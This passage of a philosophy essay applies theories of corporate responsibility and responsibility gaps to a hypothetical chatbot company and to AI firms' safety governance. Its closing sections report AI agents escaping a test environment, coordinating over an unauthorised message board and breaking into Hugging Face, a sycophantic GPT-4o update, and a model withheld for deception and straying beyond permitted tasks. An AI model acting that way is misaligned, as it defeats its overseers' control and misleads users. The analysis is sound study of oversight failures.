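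De Haan objects that Hindriks confuses having an ability with using it. A law firm is able to settle a case even if it never does and all its lawyers are determined never to. He applies this to an investment firm full of greedy people who would demote or dismiss anyone for raising a moral concern. Its members can still raise one, and their colleagues are able to listen without punishing them. He concludes that the firm is still a moral agent, though one that behaves badly, and that it deserves blame rather than an exemption.

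This depends on sharply distinguishing culture from rules, which is hard to do. De Haan thinks a greedy culture leaves a firm's competence intact because its members could behave differently. But members could also repeal a rule that bans moral questions, and he thinks such a rule removes competence while it lasts. A brave colleague can defy a culture at the next meeting, whereas a rule stays in force until someone with authority changes it. In practice, though, a habit that everyone shares may be harder to change than a rule.

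Culture may not explain all of a company's conduct either. *Lie of Emission* (2021) argues that Volkswagen's management culture and governance contributed to its fraud, but that carmakers around the world have cheated on emissions, encouraged by the prevailing structures and ideas of corporate law. Changing only Volkswagen's culture would leave those incentives in place.

### Whether the chatbot company had the reason

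The chatbot company's committee saw only the words "Testing: passed", after four summaries had removed the tester's doubt. The accounts differ on whether the danger to teenagers was a reason that the company itself had and failed to respond to.

| Account | Did the company have the reason? |
|---|---|
| French | Probably not, because the danger played no part in the decision that its structure produced |
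| Pettit | Yes, if the committee could have obtained the tester's evidence |
| Strudler | No, because the company is not an agent. The committee may be one, but it never had the reason |
| De Haan | Yes, if staff were generally able to get such evidence to the committee |
| Morrison and colleagues | Yes, if someone could make a complaint for the teenagers that the company had to consider |
| Hindriks | Yes, if staff really applied the policy of protecting minors in their work |

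On French's account, the company is in Hamlet's position because it intentionally released the update but did not intentionally release a chatbot that coaches teenagers to skip meals. Under a principle French added in 1984, other people may reasonably treat the original release as intentional if the company learns what happened and does not change how it handles testers' notes.

Pettit's condition gives the firmer answer that the company had access to the evidence and failed to use it. The note was in its own files, and a manager could have found it by asking one question. This seems more plausible than saying that a company has only the reasons that reach its committee, which would let it avoid inconvenient reasons by putting less information in the committee's slides.

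De Haan's account depends on how often warnings get through. In the earlier example, the tester's doubt had about a 41% chance of reaching the committee. He does not say what rate of success is enough for an ability, but 41% seems low for warnings about harm to children. Suppose the tester could also email the committee directly, and its members read half of such emails, whatever happened to the summaries. The chance that the doubt got through would rise to

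1 − (0.59 × 0.5) ≈ 0.70.

One extra route could therefore determine whether the company was able to connect its moral reasons with its evidence. Even if it could not do this for dieting advice, it might still respond well to concerns about privacy or fraud. It would then be a competent agent with at most an excuse for its failure over dieting advice, and it would lose that excuse if it was to blame for how its staff summarised warnings.

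The second-personal account is harder to apply, because the teenagers may not realise that the chatbot has wronged them, and their parents don't know about the advice. Morrison and colleagues allow representatives to complain for others, and want companies to make whistleblowing easier for employees. The tester's note could then count as a demand on the teenagers' behalf that the company never answered. But the tester only reported a problem of unknown frequency and made no demand, so the account suits complaints from outside better than early warnings from staff.

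Hindriks would look mainly at what the four writers usually did. If leaving out the teenagers was an unusual lapse, the company had a working policy of protecting minors and failed to follow it. If staff regularly removed such details to save space, the policy may never have influenced decisions enough to count as an effective moral perspective. Even then, De Haan would call the company a moral agent, as long as staff could have kept the details in and the committee could have acted on them.

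## Who is responsible when nobody chose the wrong

It is not obvious who should answer to the teenagers, even if the chatbot company had the reason and failed to respond to it. Each of the four people who summarised the tester's note cut only a detail or two, and the managers trusted the result.

In 1980 Thompson called this the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to an organisation's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to identify who is responsible for the results. Ibo van de Poel and colleagues later defined the problem more strictly, as a case in which it is reasonable to hold a group, but no individual, morally responsible for an outcome. A patient investigator might still find the individuals responsible in a case that fits Thompson's definition, but not in one that fits van de Poel's.

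Many philosophers speak of a responsibility gap, a shortfall between the responsibility that a harm seems to call for and what anyone can fairly assign to individuals. Da Silva (2024) points out in *Responsibility Gaps* that a harm can go unpunished without leaving a gap. If a storm destroys a house although everyone took reasonable precautions, the owner may want somebody to blame, but there is no gap because the damage doesn't call for blame.

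Blame for past actions is also different from a duty to act now. Someone may have a duty to warn the teenagers' parents or repair the chatbot without having done anything wrong. A manager who joined the company a month after the release would not be to blame for it, but would still have to help put things right.

### A town destroyed by a typing error

One thought experiment seems to leave a very large gap in responsibility. During a just war, a dozen pilots set out to bomb a military stronghold in an enemy town. Their orders allow only the minimum damage needed. The planners expect each plane to carry a third of a full load of bombs, but a typing error in an administrative order gives every plane a full load. The officer who should have checked the order has suddenly fallen ill. Standing orders require the pilots to drop everything they carry, and the punishments for disobedience are harsh.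 Fog hides the extent of the damage, and the enemy has jammed the radios, so the pilots can't check their orders. They destroy the town and kill thousands of civilians.

Nobody meant to cause thousands of deaths. The pilots had no way of knowing about the mistake, and nobody can blame the officer for falling ill. That leaves the typist, whose slip seems far too small a fault for so many deaths.

Duties for the future are much easier to find. The air force's commanders can compensate the survivors, arrange for a second person to check orders, and let pilots hold back bombs when they can neither see the target nor reach their base. They should do these things whether or not anyone deserves blame for the raid.

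A closer look also reveals more blame. Somebody designed a system in which the only check disappeared when one person fell ill, and somebody wrote the rule that pilots must drop everything. They could not have predicted this raid, but typing errors, illness, fog and jammed radios are ordinary in war. If they never asked what would happen when a check failed, they were careless with other people's lives. But they may have been no more careless than officers elsewhere whose equally bad rules never killed anyone.

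### Whether the group should carry the missing blame

Pettit thinks gaps like this are a reason to hold the group itself responsible. One of his examples, which Da Silva quotes, is a ferry that sank in the English Channel on 6 March 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found that the company's checks and management were extremely sloppy, but the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault to receive a proportionate punishment.

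In *Responsibility Incorporated*, Pettit argues that a company's members can have excuses that the company lacks. An employee may not have known about a danger or may have been under pressure. But a company that meets Pettit's conditions for responsibility had access to the evidence and could have acted on it. Blaming the company is therefore distinct from blaming its staff, and it can be right to do both. If the members' excuses also excused the company, people would have a reason to organise harmful projects so that everyone had an excuse.

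Critics reply that investigators accept excuses too easily. Thompson goes through the usual ones:

| Excuse | Thompson's reply |
|---|---|
| "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" | Everyone else could say the same, so nobody would ever be responsible |
| "I didn't know" | This fails if the ignorance was deliberate or negligent. An executive need not have foreseen the particular mistake, only that mistakes of that kind were likely |
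| "I had no choice" | Officials usually mean that they disliked all their options, and they are still responsible for choosing among them |

Thompson also recommends describing outcomes more precisely. Even if no single person can be named as the cause of all the damage from an oil spill, it may be possible to name the people who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well.

People may also owe more care at work than at home, because their decisions there affect more people. If a car part has a one-in-a-million chance of failing dangerously, a driver who buys one can ignore the risk. A carmaker that fits a million of them cannot, because the chance that at least one fails is

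1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

An engineer who approves the part with no more thought than the driver would give it is therefore careless.

These replies work well for cases like General Motors, where several people neglected duties they knew they had, but less well for the bombing raid. Thompson himself accepts that the harm can exceed the total blame even after investigators have assigned each individual a fair share.

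That shortfall matters only if blame ought to match the size of the harm, and there are reasons to doubt this. If the typist had made the same error in an order for blankets, it would have been just as careless, but nobody would have died. When an outcome is terrible, people may simply want somebody to have intended it. Collins's *Collective Responsibility Gaps* mentions experiments in which people were more likely to call an outcome intentional if it was bad than if it was neutral. The feeling that blame is missing is therefore a poor measure of how much is missing, but it isn't always mistaken. The ferry company's sloppy routines were a fault, and would have been one even if the ferry had never sunk.

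Blaming the group can also seem unfair to some of its members. The performance manager at General Motors argued in 2004 that the company should fix the switch whatever the cost, yet if everyone at the company shares its blame, so does he. Pettit can say that blaming a company is different from blaming each member. But Thompson points out that individuals always bear the consequences, because only they can pay, apologise or change anything. Thompson doesn't oppose fining companies, and thinks the case for fines does not depend on whether a company is a moral agent.

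*The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* accepts Pettit's claim that companies can bear moral responsibility, but argues that people should not assign it to them, because doing so achieves nothing useful that other means could not and conflicts with the basic values of a liberal society. The first reason is plausible for compensation and deterrence, which fines can provide. It is less convincing if the victims want an acknowledgement that the company wronged them, as United Airlines' critics apparently did.

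### Why shared decisions split responsibility

A company could try to prevent gaps in responsibility by changing how it decides, but Braham and van Hees prove in *Voids or Fragmentation* that this has a drawback. On their account, a competent person is responsible for a feature of an outcome if their act contributed to it and they had another reasonable option that was less likely to do so. An act contributes if it was a necessary part of some set of events that was enough to produce the result. If three managers vote unanimously under majority rule, each vote contributes, because any two votes are enough and both votes in a pair are needed.

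A void is an outcome that nobody is responsible for. Suppose two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. There are two equally likely places, and each friend goes to a different one. Neither is responsible for their failure to meet, because going to the other place would have been no more likely to succeed.

Responsibility is fragmented when people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. Braham and van Hees illustrate this with a hiring committee, but their example can be adapted to the chatbot company. Suppose the three managers each vote for a different plan, without knowing how the others will vote, and the chair's choice breaks the tie. The update goes out immediately to everyone.

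| Manager | Vote | Responsible for releasing before a repair? | Responsible for including teenagers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Release now to everyone | Yes | Yes |
| B | Release now to adults only | Yes | No |
| C | Release to everyone after a repair | No | Yes |

B's vote helped create the tie that the chair broke, and B could have made an early release less likely by voting for C's plan. But B had already chosen the plan least likely to include teenagers. C had chosen the plan least likely to lead to an early release, but could have made the inclusion of teenagers less likely by voting for B's plan. The teenagers were harmed only because the release was early and included them, so B and C are each responsible for one feature that would have been harmless without the other feature.

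The theorem concerns three things that a company might want from its procedure:

- No member is a dictator, meaning someone who can force any possible outcome whatever the others do.
- There is never a void, so somebody is responsible for every feature of every outcome.
- There is never fragmentation, so everyone who is responsible for any feature is responsible for the same ones.

A company can rule out both voids and fragmentation only by letting one person decide everything, which would waste what everyone else knows. Braham and van Hees think it is better to accept fragmentation than voids, because when nobody is responsible for a serious harm, nobody has that responsibility as a reason to prevent the next one.

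Fragmentation still makes responsibility hard to divide. To decide how much B owes the teenagers compared with what the chair owes them, somebody has to judge whether releasing early was worse than including teenagers, and anyone who wants to avoid blame can dispute the answer. People with equal votes may also carry unequal responsibility.

The theorem shows that every procedure without a dictator has at least one possible pattern of choices that leads to a void or to fragmentation, but it does not show that these problems are common. Braham and van Hees had earlier argued that voids are unlikely in committees. Pettit finds a void when the employee-owned company votes on each premise and buys the safety guard, although every employee opposed buying it. Braham and van Hees disagree, because each employee could have voted strategically to stop the purchase. Whether there is a void therefore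 depends on whether it is fair to expect committee members to vote against their own beliefs.

The theorem also assumes that everyone has the relevant knowledge, which is missing when a reason is lost. Braham and van Hees discuss voids that arise when everyone has a false but justified belief, though they consider the conditions for such voids peculiar. At the chatbot company, the conditions look fairly ordinary. If the managers had good reason to trust the slide, all three could justifiably believe that the update was safe.

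### Who could have stopped it alone

In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) reach a similar result from a stricter definition. They count a person as responsible for an outcome only if, at some point in the process, that person could have prevented it whatever anyone else did.

Their first example is the launch of American Minuteman II nuclear missiles. The president must authorise a launch, and then two officers must simultaneously turn keys 12 feet apart. All three people are responsible for a launch, because any one of them could have stopped it. If the missiles stay in the ground, nobody is responsible, because no one person could have guaranteed a launch.

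When everyone knows what has happened so far, a procedure has no responsibility gaps if and only if it is what Naumov and Tao call an elected dictatorship. In such a procedure, the process always reaches a point where one person can decide the outcome either way, though it need not be the same person each time. The result is more complicated when people lack information about earlier choices.

The two definitions give different answers about who is responsible for a harmful release:

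| How the company decided | Naumov and Tao | Braham and van Hees |
|---|---|---|
| All three managers had to approve | All three | All three |
| Majority vote by secret ballot | Nobody | Everyone who voted for release |
| A director who could have decided alone left it to the committee's majority vote | The director | The director and everyone who voted for release |

The second row is a good reason not to treat Naumov and Tao's definition as a full account of blame. Three managers could vote unanimously for a product they knew to be deadly, and by that definition none of them would be responsible, because each could have been outvoted. This is close to the excuse that someone else would have done it. The definition is more useful for identifying who in a company has the power to stop a release alone.

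The third row comes from their example of a dean who avoids an unpopular decision by handing it to a committee. The dean remains responsible for whatever the committee decides. Participants in the Zurich experiment judged differently, since they mainly punished whoever made the final choice.

*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) examines the opposite problem, in which two or more people are responsible for the same outcome. Naumov and Tao call this diffusion, which they define by who has power rather than, as psychologists do, by how people feel. If the US president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, each could have made the bill law, so each can blame the other. When people act in turn and can see earlier choices, only an elected dictatorship can avoid diffusion, and with two people, one of them must be a dictator from the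 start. A secret majority vote also avoids it, but only because it leaves nobody responsible under this definition.

### Which groups can have which responsibilities

The missing responsibility discussed so far has mostly been blame. Collins distinguishes blame from causing an outcome and from having a duty to act, and she distinguishes three kinds of group. Her main example is the Great Pacific Garbage Patch, a vast area of ocean full of tiny pieces of plastic.

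| Kind of group | Example | Can it cause harm? | Can it deserve blame? | Can it have a duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People or firms with no common goal or procedure | All users of plastic | Yes | No | No |
| Members who pursue a common goal but have no procedure for deciding as a group | The plastics lobby | Yes | Probably not | No |
| An organisation with its own way of deciding | BP | Yes | Yes, if it had a bad enough will and produced the harm | Yes, if it is able to act and there is a good reason why it must |

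Collins argues that a loose group can be a cause even when no member is. Without Coca-Cola's bottles, another company's might have ended up in the same patch of plastic in the sea, but without plastic users there would be no patch. She compares this to a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. If the pigeon pecks at a crimson target, it does so because the target is red, not because it is crimson, since it would also have pecked at a scarlet one.

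The same test can help decide whether a company or an employee caused a harm. Collins would call the company the cause if its procedures more or less ensured that something like the disaster would happen, but not if the disaster depended on one worker acting outside the job. In the earlier example, the four summaries dropped the tester's doubt 59% of the time. If other writers would have done much the same, the cause was the chain of summaries, and replacing one careless writer would not have helped much.

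Duties can also have gaps, of three kinds. First, a company may be unable to do what people think it should. The chatbot company would be unable to warn its teenage users, for example, if it kept no record of which users were teenagers. Second, there may be no good reason why this company in particular must act. Its shareholders might argue this if they thought it owed outsiders nothing beyond what the law requires. Third, a company may fail to do its duty. If the chatbot company promised to repair the chatbot and then didn't, it would have this kind of gap, but it would be clear whom to blame.

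### Adding up what employees know

Responsibility gaps are a practical problem for the law because many offences require a person to have known something, and in a large company perhaps no single employee knew enough. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, a court can add together what the employees knew and treat the company as having known all of it.

According to Covington, the doctrine's best-known source is still the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), the case of the unreported cash withdrawals. LexPlug explains that each of the customer's cheques was for less than $10,000, but that the court held the bank had to report the combined amount.

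Later courts have been more willing to combine facts about different employees than to infer from them that the company had a guilty state of mind. In *Saba v. Compagnie Nationale Air France* (1996), the federal appeals court in Washington held that separate acts of negligence by employees do not combine into wrongful intent by the company. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), the same court set aside a civil verdict against a government contractor because the trial judge had allowed the jury to combine what different employees knew to find that the company knew its claims for payment were false. In *Southland Securities v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004), a securities fraud case, another federal appeals court looked for the necessary state of mind in the individual officials responsible for a statement, not in the company's employees as a whole.

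These limits leave much of Pettit's deficit in place. Adding the tester's finding to the analyst's figures might show that the chatbot company knew it was endangering many teenagers. But if an offence required intent, a prosecutor could not establish intent by combining four careless summaries.

If courts never combined what a company's employees knew, the company could protect itself by keeping its units ignorant of one another's work. But if courts always did, they could punish a company for failing to connect two facts among millions that only hindsight made important. A court could reduce this danger by asking whether one person who knew both facts would have seen the connection at the time. The single decider, for example, probably would have connected the tester's finding with the analyst's figure.

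### Responsibility for the organisation's design

Thompson's solution is to ask who is responsible for the way the organisation works, as well as who caused a particular harm. If people know that a structure is dangerous and have the power to change it, but don't, others can hold them responsible for the resulting harm, even if it is very large.

Looking for the people responsible for an organisation's faulty structure after a disaster often leads back to the problem of many hands, because the structure usually comes from many decisions over many years. Some of the people who made those decisions will have left, and those who noticed the faults may have had no power to correct them. Thompson therefore wants organisations to appoint overseers in advance to monitor the structure and make or recommend changes. If the overseers neglect this job, everyone will know whom to blame, even if many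 other people contributed to the disaster.

The overseers need to be independent, so that nobody can put undue pressure on them, and they need to know the organisation well. It is hard to meet both requirements, because people often learn how an organisation really works from friends inside it. Official inquiries can lack independence too. One chair of the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 later said that its report had not blamed individuals because a list of "bad actors" would have blown the commission apart.

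Thompson admits the irony of solving a problem of many hands by adding overseers, who are more hands. The overseers could also become scapegoats, especially if they can only recommend changes. In that case, whoever rejects a recommendation should share the responsibility, which requires a record of what the overseers proposed and who rejected it.

An overseer at the chatbot company could sample testers' notes every few months and check how many of their warnings had reached the committee. She would not need to read transcripts or understand eating disorders to do this. If she found that more than half the warnings had disappeared and did nothing, she would share the blame for the next one lost, whatever it was about. If she had checked carefully and found that almost all of them got through, she would have a good excuse when one did not, and again, perhaps nobody would deserve much blame.

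## How safety concerns have fared in AI companies' release decisions

An overseer inside the chatbot company could find out who had read each tester's note. People outside an AI company have to rely on its published rules, its own accounts of what went wrong, leaked documents and complaints from former staff. Most of the detailed evidence concerns OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and has written at length about two of its failures.

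### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version the company adopted in April 2025, sets out who does what before a release that might carry severe risks:

| Task | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Test | Staff who prepare a report on what the model can do and another on the safeguards around it |
| Advise | The Safety Advisory Group, whose members and chair the company's leaders appoint |
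| Decide | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses |
| Stop | The board of directors, which has a Safety and Security Committee and can reverse a decision |

The advisers can recommend a release, ask for more evidence or call for stronger safeguards, but under the framework they can't "filibuster", and the company's leaders can decide without them.

Because one person makes the decision, the voting problems described earlier don't arise, and it is clear who should answer for the result. But the chief executive relies on the advisers' conclusions, and the advisers rely on other people's reports, so a doubt can be left out at either step.

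The board's power is less clear. OpenAI (2025) told governments before a summit in Paris that the board's safety committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. Fortune (2025) describes the committee as a four-person panel, led by the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, that can halt releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring as a business, points out that directors deciding on safety may consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Raz would have called this rule an exclusionary reason. The campaign is less sure that the committee can stop a release, a power it says the committee "supposedly" has.

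A board's power to reverse decisions works only if its directors learn of a problem in time and recognise it. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, has appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He led alignment research there until 2021, working on how to make AI systems behave as people intend.

The *Preparedness Framework* also leaves out most of the harms a tester might notice. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity capabilities, and AI's ability to improve itself. To be added, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. Advice to teenagers on skipping meals would probably not qualify, since the harm is gradual and websites gave such advice long before chatbots did. Like the security reviewer in the fictional company, the advisers can reasonably ignore this harm, but only if somebody else is weighing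 it.

In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law. It covers more risks, including large-scale manipulation and loss of human control over a model. It also commits OpenAI to recording why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and what might make that judgement wrong. An investigator could use this record to tell whether OpenAI had weighed a concern or lost it. However, the framework is about disasters, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people, so the dieting advice would probably not appear in the record either.

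### The disputed end of the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. The Next Web repeated the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) and later added OpenAI's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

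The dispute is partly about what to call the new arrangement. OpenAI agrees that separate research leaders now handle cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, and that they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. According to the Financial Times, these leaders work within existing teams. Dylan Scandinaro, the previous head of Preparedness, now works on self-improving AI. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists a "Head of Preparedness" among the people who can propose changes to it, but it is unclear whether anyone still has that job.

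The Next Web gives reasons both to worry about the change and to welcome it. No single team now sees all the findings, so everyone might miss a danger that a biologist and a security specialist could only recognise together. But colleagues can file warnings with a central team and forget them, and specialists who sit with the engineers may notice more. Much depends on whether Jain or the Safety Advisory Group combines the specialists' findings, which an organisation chart can't settle.

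### How Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta compare

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (December 2025) scored 12 AI companies' published policies on catastrophic risk against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

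The policies they compared divide decisions differently. At Anthropic, reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards go to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include approving decisions to train or deploy models. The two then share their decisions with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. Anthropic seeks comments on their conclusions but has no standing committee of advisers. OpenAI has such a committee but no officer equivalent to Anthropic's.

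Meta's policy mentions a leadership team that makes decisions and consults outside experts where relevant. Google DeepMind's describes an internal process for judging its safeguards and treats outside advice as optional, but is vaguer about who is in charge. The governance scores of the four companies reflect this:

| Criterion | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
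| Rules for deciding whether to go ahead | 75% | 75% | 50% or more | 75% |
| Named owners of each risk | 25% or less | 50% | 25% or less | 25% or less |
| Management committee for risk | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Executive risk officer | 0% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| People whose job is to challenge management | 50% | 25% | 10% or less | 25% |
| All governance criteria | 35% | 49% | 12% | 15% |

The companies are much better at describing how they decide than at naming who is responsible for a risk. Of the 12, only Microsoft clearly assigned risks to particular senior executives, and it scored 75% for this. General Motors also had an elaborate procedure for deciding on recalls, but the faulty switch took years to reach that procedure because staff had not classed stalling as a safety problem. A good rule for deciding on known dangers does little for a concern that nobody is responsible for. Most of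 the 12 companies also scored close to zero for commitments to look for risks they had not already listed.

These scores measure companies' documents rather than their behaviour. Google DeepMind may have committees that its policy doesn't mention, and a company could describe an excellent committee and then ignore it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and they also acknowledge that the scoring involves personal judgement. All six of them worked at SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for stricter risk management, and the criteria follow an earlier proposal that three of them helped to write. Another assessor might give less weight to whether a company has an executive risk officer.

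They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without explaining why. Barkett and colleagues suggested that outsiders could detect normalised deviance by checking whether companies revise their policies after safety findings or after a competitor's move. This is difficult to check if a company doesn't give its reasons. OpenAI's framework openly allows it to relax its safeguards if another company releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

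### GPT-4o in April 2025

Published policies cannot show what happens when a tester feels uneasy about a model that everyone else likes, but OpenAI faced this situation with the GPT-4o update it released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published a week later, explains how this happened.

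OpenAI's developers often test many small changes separately, then combine them into one model. This time the changes included better use of customers' feedback, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone. During training, a scoring system rates the model's answers, and the model shifts towards the kinds of answer that score well. One of the changes added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer to hear that they are right, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

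The combined model then went through several checks:

| Check | What it looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Ability in areas such as maths and coding, and general chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI mentions no failure |
| Expert testers | How the model felt to use | Some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
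| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI then had to choose between the good results and what it called "the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because of the positive signals from users.

By Sunday 27 April the company could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

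### What OpenAI lost and what it overruled

Whoever made the decision knew about the testers' unease but gave it less weight than the user trial. The concern was outweighed rather than lost, so the decision, which OpenAI has since called wrong, was a mistake of judgement.

However, the concern was vague by the time anyone weighed it. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but nobody explicitly raised it during hands-on testing, where some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process. No test before release measured sycophancy.

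This research is the best candidate for a reason that was lost. One part of OpenAI understood why an over-agreeable model could be dangerous and another had a model that seemed slightly off, but the release process did not connect the two. A single person who knew about the research, the testers' comments and the new score based on users' approval would probably have suspected sycophancy. That person would also have had an official reason to care, because OpenAI's published principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy. They might still have released the update, but they would have weighed a recognisable danger against the good results.

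Nobody seems to have noticed how the changes interacted until after the release. This resembles the earlier example of parts that are safe alone but dangerous together, except that OpenAI did test the whole, using tests that weren't designed to find this problem.

The user trial was also weaker evidence than it looked. Suppose that 10% of updates are seriously sycophantic, and that users like 90% of these and 70% of the rest. If users like an update, the chance that it is sycophantic is

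(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7) = 12.5%.

So a successful trial makes sycophancy slightly more likely, because people enjoy flattery. Now suppose that testers feel uneasy about 60% of sycophantic updates and 10% of the rest, whatever the users think. If users like an update and the testers are uneasy, the chance of sycophancy is

(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 46%.

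These numbers are invented, but they show why OpenAI should not have treated the trial as an answer to the testers' concern. The trial measured whether people liked the model, and the testers were worried about a fault that people might like. Like Boisjoly before the Challenger launch, they had an expert's sense that something was wrong but no figures to counter other people's.

OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception, unreliability or personality flaws block a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the user trials looked good. Until then, it had used its deception tests mostly to track progress. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, try some updates with volunteers first, and announce even small changes.

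OpenAI wrote this account of its own failure within days. The account uses "we decided" without naming a person or committee, the habit Thompson criticised in official inquiries. Readers can't tell whether the person who approved the release had read the testers' comments or only a line about them in a summary. They also can't tell whether the researchers who studied emotional reliance had heard about the update before the public did.

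### Warnings before the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was not deciding on a release at the time, and the model mainly responsible was a research prototype it did not intend to release. The incident is still relevant to release decisions because staff had to decide whether to stop a dangerous activity, and OpenAI has published some of what they knew.

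In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report mentions no further action |
| 27 June | After an alert, responders traced suspicious traffic to a security test and found agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
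| 5 July | After a system failure, responders found that somebody or something had taken control of an internal software store | They took the store offline and fixed several weaknesses |
| 7 July | Leaders of incident response still did not understand the significance of the message board | Security tests resumed |
| 19–20 July | Staff noticed suspicious activity and connected it with the break-in at Hugging Face | They informed Hugging Face, and OpenAI went public on 21 July |

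The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI made the connection about eight weeks after the first observation.

The on-call staff in June considered stopping the test, so they weighed at least some of the danger. Safety concerns were more clearly lost afterwards. Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI writes that on 5 and 6 July neither its existence nor its significance was "apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Those leaders were dealing with what looked like compromised software. A single person who knew about the forbidden internet access in May, the alert in June and the takeover in July would surely have considered the risk to other companies before letting the tests resume.

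Structural secrecy is a likely explanation, since the warnings reached different people as different kinds of problem. Uncertainty absorption may also have contributed. "No need to stop the test" is an easy conclusion to pass on, and anyone who received it without the details would have had little reason to ask about a message board. The company did have an incident plan for such cases, which, according to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers how to judge the severity of a possible incident and which teams to notify. The technical report does not state whether anyone applied the plan in May or June.

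Some of the failure came before the reporting stage, because OpenAI had not looked for the danger and so nobody had a warning to pass on. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

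Outside confirmation of OpenAI's account is limited. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and mostly studied the period from 7 to 13 July. Their remit excluded the events in May and OpenAI's own investigation. They did not see the technical report before OpenAI published it. Their findings support the company's account of the attack but not its account of who knew what beforehand.

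That account therefore rests on OpenAI's word. It is fairly credible that the early warnings existed, since OpenAI had little to gain by inventing warnings it had missed. The account is weaker evidence of why nobody acted on them. "Not apparent to leaders" could mean that leaders never received a message, or that they received one and did not read it carefully. The report also does not give the number of similar alerts that turned out to be harmless. If there were hundreds, the one on 27 June may have stood out only in hindsight.

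OpenAI has since made pausing the default response to its most urgent alerts. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), these alerts now go to the safety, security and research teams at once, and the teams should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June the test went on because nobody thought it had to stop, much as Challenger flew because the engineers couldn't prove that it was unsafe. The new procedure could still fail if each of the three teams waits for the others to act.

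### A release that OpenAI withheld

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Jain said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to Reuters' summary of a Wall Street Journal report, the model was more deceptive than OpenAI wanted and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was permitted to do.

In early 2025 OpenAI rarely let its tests for deception block a release, but 17 months later it withheld a major model partly because of deception. On the public evidence, OpenAI weighed this moral reason and followed it, which also fits the promise it made after GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists alignment tests as a step before the company's own staff use a model, and so before customers do.

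Safety concerns could still stop expensive work at OpenAI, whatever happened to the Preparedness team. A month before it shelved the model, the company paused part of its training work for two weeks because it had found that its Astra models might be capable of severe cyberattacks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

Both concerns had advantages that the GPT-4o testers' unease lacked. The company had already decided to test for these problems, and the results gave it definite evidence. The concerns also arose soon after a public scandal. And an AI model that deceives people or exceeds its instructions is a poor product, so a company interested only in profit might have withheld it too. Ladd would have pointed out that the managers could have treated the test results as a forecast of lawsuits and lost customers.

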